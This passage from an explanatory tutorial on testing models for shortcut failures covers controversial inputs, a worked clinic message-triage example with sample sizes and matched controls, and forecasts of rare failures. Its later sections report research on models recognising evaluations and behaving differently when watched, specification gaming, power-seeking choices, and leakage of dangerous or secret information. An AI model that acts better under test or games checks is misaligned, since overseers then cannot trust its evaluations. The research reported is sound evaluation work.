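DivDis produces new models, so it does not directly show what an existing network has learned. A tester could treat the heads as candidate rules, run the existing network on the photographs on which they disagree, and count how often its predictions match each head's. This requires no labels.

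### Errors that all the models share

As with estimates of accuracy, agreement between models does not prove they are right. If all the translation systems being compared follow the profession rule, a search for disagreements will miss the sentences about female doctors.

Such shared errors can be common. Wang and colleagues mention that VGG16BN and ResNet34 give the same wrong label to 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, or 42%. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that fool image classifiers, so the rate would be lower elsewhere. Still, with so many possible labels, independent mistakes would rarely match. VGG16BN and ResNet34 are the pair that the MAD competition separated most usefully, yet they share many errors that it could never find.

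A tester can reduce the problem by choosing models that differ in more than their random seed. The digit experiment needed a generative model to produce recognisable digits, and comparing only standard classifiers would not have shown which kind of model was closer to human judgement. People can also serve as one of the models. Golan and colleagues point out that an adversarial example is a special case of a controversial input, because a model disagrees with the correct answer on it. A written rule can also take the place of a model, as in HANS, whose sentence pairs distinguish three shortcuts from the rules of English grammar. Those pairs exposed errors that all four models had in common.

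Labelling some inputs on which the models agree is also worthwhile. If a tester checks 100 of these at random and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the agreed answers are wrong. This estimate applies only to the pool she sampled from.

### Language models that write free text

The sentence experiment compared probabilities, but testers of current language models usually compare written answers. Two answers with different wording can both be correct, just as two labels can both be correct for a photograph of two objects. Questions with short, fixed answers mostly avoid this problem.

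Models can also disagree by chance, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, two of its answers will differ 42% of the time. A tester should therefore ask each model every question several times, and keep only the questions on which answers from different models differ much more often than repeated answers from the same model.

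Makers of commercial models rarely let outsiders compute gradients, so searching a pool of existing questions is more practical than creating inputs from noise. Golan and colleagues suggest a compromise for specialised classifiers, such as those that judge film reviews. Researchers would search for sentences on which the classifiers disagree, using a strong language model to keep the sentences well formed.

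Shared errors may be a particular problem for language models because they learn from similar text. For example, if GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decode a cipher into the same probable but wrong sentence, comparing their answers won't reveal the error. A few lines of code can decode the cipher exactly, so comparing the models' answers with the program's output would expose the error.

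## Turning a forecast into a valid test set

Testers can use a suspected shortcut, a known mechanism or a search for disagreements to find inputs on which a model might fail. To conclude much from those inputs, they need matched controls, correct labels and enough examples, and they need to decide before seeing the results how to judge them.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to label patients' messages "urgent" or "routine". In the training data, almost every message about an appointment was routine, and patients with a dangerous symptom almost always mentioned it first. The developer suspects the model treats a question about an appointment as a sign that the message is routine. If so, the model may label a message "routine" when the patient reports chest pain and also asks to move an appointment.

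### Writing down what each rule predicts

At least three rules fit nearly all the training data:

- **Symptom rule:** a message is urgent if it reports a dangerous symptom anywhere.
- **Appointment rule:** a message is routine if it asks about an appointment. Otherwise the symptom decides.
- **First-sentence rule:** a message is urgent if its first sentence reports a dangerous symptom.

The clinic wants the symptom rule. To tell the three rules apart, the developer writes messages in sets of four, with each set built around one symptom.

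| Version | Example | Symptom rule | Appointment rule | First-sentence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, then request | I've had chest pain since this morning. Can I move Tuesday's appointment? | Urgent | Routine | Urgent |
| Symptom, then thanks | I've had chest pain since this morning. Thank you for your help last week. | Urgent | Urgent | Urgent |
| Request, then symptom | Can I move Tuesday's appointment? I've had chest pain since this morning. | Urgent | Routine | Routine |
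| Thanks, then symptom | Thank you for your help last week. I've had chest pain since this morning. | Urgent | Urgent | Routine |

The "symptom, then thanks" inputs are the matched control for the "symptom, then request" inputs. Both put the same symptom first and are about the same length. The "thanks, then symptom" inputs test the first-sentence rule without mentioning an appointment.

A model that always followed the appointment rule would mislabel every message that contains a request. The training data contained a few exceptions, so the developer expects the model to follow the rule only some of the time. She forecasts that it will label at least 20% of the "symptom, then request" messages as routine, compared with about 5% of their controls. She also forecasts that the order of the sentences will make no difference.

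### Choosing the number of inputs

To detect a difference between failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of inputs needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level). The 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it does exist (the power). For 20% and 5%, n = 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225 = 72, and a slightly more exact formula gives 75. Smaller differences need far more inputs, such as about 430 in each group to distinguish 10% from 5%.

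The formula treats the groups as independent, but the developer's messages come in matched pairs. If some symptoms are hard for the model regardless of the rest of the message, the pairing cancels out that difficulty, so fewer pairs are enough.

Each of her 75 sets should describe a different symptom or a different patient's account of it. She would learn much less from three hundred messages built from ten symptoms, because messages about the same symptom tend to succeed or fail together. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), a study of tests that language models write for computer programs, handles this by averaging repeated runs within each task and treating the task as the unit of analysis.

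A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a test of 300 inputs would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of producing no failures. Passing all 300 therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. To support a claim that it is below 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 inputs with no failures.

### Checking that the inputs are valid

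A program or a language model can write hundreds of test inputs quickly, but some may make no sense or have the wrong label. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three programs that generate images for testing digit classifiers, including DeepXplore. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its training images, and counted a test image as invalid if the autoencoder assigned it too low a probability. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the share was over 90% when the change covered part of the image, but under 1% for another type of change.

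In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) instead define a valid input as one that a person who knows the subject can confidently label. Two of 220 raters judged each image, and the researchers discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity. The table compares the raters' judgements with the results of the validator that Dola and colleagues proposed.

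| Generator and type of image | Valid according to the validator | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The validator rejected many digits that people could read easily, only because their backgrounds were not completely black. The 42% therefore partly measures how unfamiliar the images were. A filter that removes whatever looks unlike the training data will remove many of the inputs needed to test a forecast about out-of-distribution behavior.

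Changed labels were a bigger problem than meaningless images. On house numbers, Sinvad often turned one digit into another, such as a 5 into a 1. If the classifier then output "1", it was right, but Sinvad counted an error. Only about 8% of the errors Sinvad reported there involved both a valid image and a real mistake. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), a later comparison with 364 human participants, avoided automatic validators because they miss changed labels.

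### Tests written by language models

A language model can write test inputs from a description of the weakness, but those inputs need similar checks. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a generator that rewrites 100 problems in seven ways, such as adding irrelevant context or conflicting instructions, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks confirm that each rewrite keeps the quantities needed for the answer. For most types of change, they also confirm that the meaning is the same or that the generator added the text it was asked to add. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 (79%) passed. The researchers labeled each surviving test with its measured severity, because the generator did not always produce the severity they had requested. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing applications built on language models, likewise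 warns that its generator sometimes writes inputs without the intended features.

A valid test may still reveal little. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests that a language model had written for computer programs. The tests fell mainly into two groups, those that most programs passed and those that most programs failed, so many did little to distinguish between programs. The developer avoids this problem by checking each message against her table of predictions before using it.

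She asks a language model to write the symptom sentences and two nurses to label every finished message. The nurses see neither her forecast nor the tested model's answers. She keeps a set only if both nurses call all four versions urgent, because otherwise "routine" might be a reasonable answer. For example, a patient who calmly asks to move an appointment may be less ill.

She should also write more sets than she needs. If messages passed independently at a rate of 79%, all four versions would pass in only 39% of sets, and she would have to write about 195 sets to keep 75. Checking the symptom sentences on their own first would avoid much of this waste, because a mild symptom invalidates all four versions.

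### Fixing the analysis and reporting the result

Before running the model, the developer records her two forecasts, the comparison that will decide each one, the significance level and her reasons for excluding messages. She also fixes the number of answers to sample per message at one.

The model labels 18 of the 75 "symptom, then request" messages routine (24%), and 3 of the 75 controls (4%). The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 to 30. In 17 sets the model fails only on the message with the request, in two it fails only on the control, and in one it fails on both. If the request had no effect, each of the 19 sets with one failure would be equally likely to have it on either message. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 2, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.0007.

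The result supports the forecast that requests cause failures, but it does not establish that the failure rate is at least 20%, because the 95% interval for the observed rate of 24% runs from about 16% to 35%.

Her forecast about the order was wrong. The model fails on 33 of the "request, then symptom" messages (44%) and on 12 of the "thanks, then symptom" messages (16%), so it makes more mistakes when the symptom comes last, with or without a request. She should report the miss. She can then propose that the model gives extra weight to the first sentence and treats appointments as a sign of a routine message, but she needs new messages to test that idea.

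Researchers can report results that don't fit a forecast, even when it is tempting to rewrite the forecast instead. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* does this. For one experiment, the researchers set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance, and they report that neither model met the rule for equivalence or the one for superiority. They also disclose that they changed the set of faults in that experiment after seeing how many faults qualified, but before seeing any model's results.

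### Selection effects

The developer chose her messages without looking at the model's answers. Many test sets are instead made by running a model on a large pool of inputs and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Such a set is unfair to that model in any comparison. Suppose models A and B each mislabel 100 of 1,000 messages, including 50 that both mislabel. On the 100 messages that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000. Choosing the messages that B gets wrong would reverse the ranking.

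Chance can also make inputs look hard. If a model has a 10% chance of mislabeling each message, it will fail on about 100 of 1,000 messages in one run, but it will get about 90 of those right on a second run. A tester who selects inputs that a model got wrong should measure the failure rate on new answers to them. To compare models, she can select inputs by a written rule or with a model outside the comparison.

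Adjusting a scenario until one model fails has a similar effect. Anthropic notes that failure rates in its constructed scenarios may differ between models partly because its researchers did not find the version most likely to make the other models fail.

### From the test set to the rate in use

Across all 300 messages the model fails 22% of the time, but the clinic should not expect that rate, because three-quarters of the test consists of unusual messages. If the developer knows how common each kind of message is, she can correct for this by reweighting:

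failure rate in use = Σ (share of real messages of each kind) × (failure rate for that kind).

Suppose she counts the four kinds in a large sample of the clinic's urgent messages. She counts messages that contain only a symptom as "symptom, then thanks", and messages with other polite openings as "thanks, then symptom".

| Kind of message | Share of real urgent messages | Failure rate in the test | Failures per 10,000 urgent messages |
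|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, then request | 3% | 24% | 72 |
| Request, then symptom | 1% | 44% | 44 |
| Thanks, then symptom | 10% | 16% | 160 |
| Symptom, then thanks | 86% | 4% | 344 |
| All | 100% | | 620 |

The estimated failure rate in use is 6.2%. Messages with a request account for fewer than a fifth of the failures. If the developer made the model ignore appointments completely, so that it treated requests like thanks, the rate would fall only to 5.3%.

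More than half of the estimated failures come from the most common kind of message, but the test found only 3 failures in 75 of these, so their true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. The developer should therefore label more of these ordinary messages next, even though they are the least interesting for her forecast.

Reweighting corrects the proportion of each kind of message, but not the differences between constructed and real messages of the same kind. Real patients misspell words and describe symptoms vaguely, and the constructed messages may be easier or harder than theirs.

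### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose the developer retrains the model and then finds no failures in 1,000 real urgent messages. The true failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300 failures in a group of clinics that receives 100,000 urgent messages a year.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each input's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A simple count of failures misses this information, because a message that the model labelled correctly may still have had a 1% chance of the wrong label. The developer can read this chance from the probability the model gives to "routine". For longer answers, she could estimate it by sampling many answers and counting those that show the behaviour.

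The method extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities:

1. Convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what fraction of inputs, S, would exceed each one.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in use, n, by setting S = 1/n, and convert the score back to a probability.

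A straight line here means that each tenfold increase in the number of inputs shrinks −log p for the worst input by the same factor. Suppose the line gives a failure probability of 10⁻³ for the worst message in 100 and 10⁻² for the worst in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 3 to 2, a factor of 2/3. The forecast is therefore 10⁻¹·³³, or 4.6%, for the worst message in 10,000 and 10⁻⁰·⁸⁹, or 13%, for the worst in 100,000.

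At least one failure can be likely even if the highest failure probability for any single message is low. If each of 100,000 messages independently had a failure probability of 0.00001, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Jones and colleagues forecast whether Claude models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A baseline that fitted a normal curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts.

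A second experiment tested whether any of a large number of system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose actions such as seeking power in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice under any of the prompts were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

The straight-line forecast fails when the small sample lacks the kind of input that causes the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models tested.

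They therefore propose changing the model so that the line fits it better. During fine-tuning, a program repeatedly splits a set of inputs into a small sample and a large one, uses the small sample to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. However, a model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, one version of the training greatly improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version prevents this by ignoring any adjustment signal that would raise an input's risk score.

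In the password game, the main version reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold, while training the model simply to leak less reduced it less than 6-fold. For an agent that had to avoid traps on a grid, the new training did no better than ordinary training for better performance, reducing the error 14-fold compared with 15-fold. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error 3.2-fold. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the two main tasks were artificial.

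Both methods rely on the sample resembling the inputs the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues assume that both sets of inputs come from the same source, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum can train for a known difference between the sources, but only if they have samples from both. They also prove that two sources can be almost indistinguishable overall and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the model receives enough inputs. The developer therefore needs a random sample of real messages, because she cannot extrapolate from her 300 constructed ones to the clinic's worst case.

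An alternative is importance sampling, which deliberately includes many inputs likely to cause failures and then reweights them. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test.

### When the model recognises the test

Constructed inputs often look artificial, and language models can detect this. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of three companies' model families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a related distinction inside six models, where linear probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7.

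These results show that models can distinguish tests from real use, but not whether this affects their behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tested this in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* by altering the activations associated with recognising a test. This changed how the models handled safety-related requests, and the effect differed between models. A model that recognises a test may behave better in order to pass it, or comply more readily with a harmful request because the stakes don't seem real. A test can therefore overstate or understate how safely a model behaves in real use.

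Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it mentions the test in its written reasoning. According to Bharadwaj, researchers at the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models do this more often and that it makes them look safer than they are. But Jonnalagadda (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only limited effects on behaviour when they inserted such remarks into models' reasoning or removed them. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models made very few such remarks, but that some of them probably noticed anyway.

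*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an official assessment in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a model was aligned because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

The clinic's developer can check her own messages by mixing them with real ones and asking the model which are which. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper limit on recognition, since a model that cannot tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly. The answers may also depend on how the question is worded, so she should try several versions. An AUROC near 0.5 would be reassuring. If it is closer to 0.9, she could instead take real urgent messages and add only the sentence about the appointment or the thanks.

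Her matched controls give some protection, because the two versions should look about equally artificial. But if the model recognizes that it is being tested, it may read both versions more carefully and fail less often on each. That could shrink the difference between the failure rates, so a test that finds no effect would be weak evidence that the model is safe to use. Recognizing the test could also create a false difference if an appointment request next to chest pain looks more like a trick question than a thank-you does. She can check for this by comparing how often the model identifies each version as a test.
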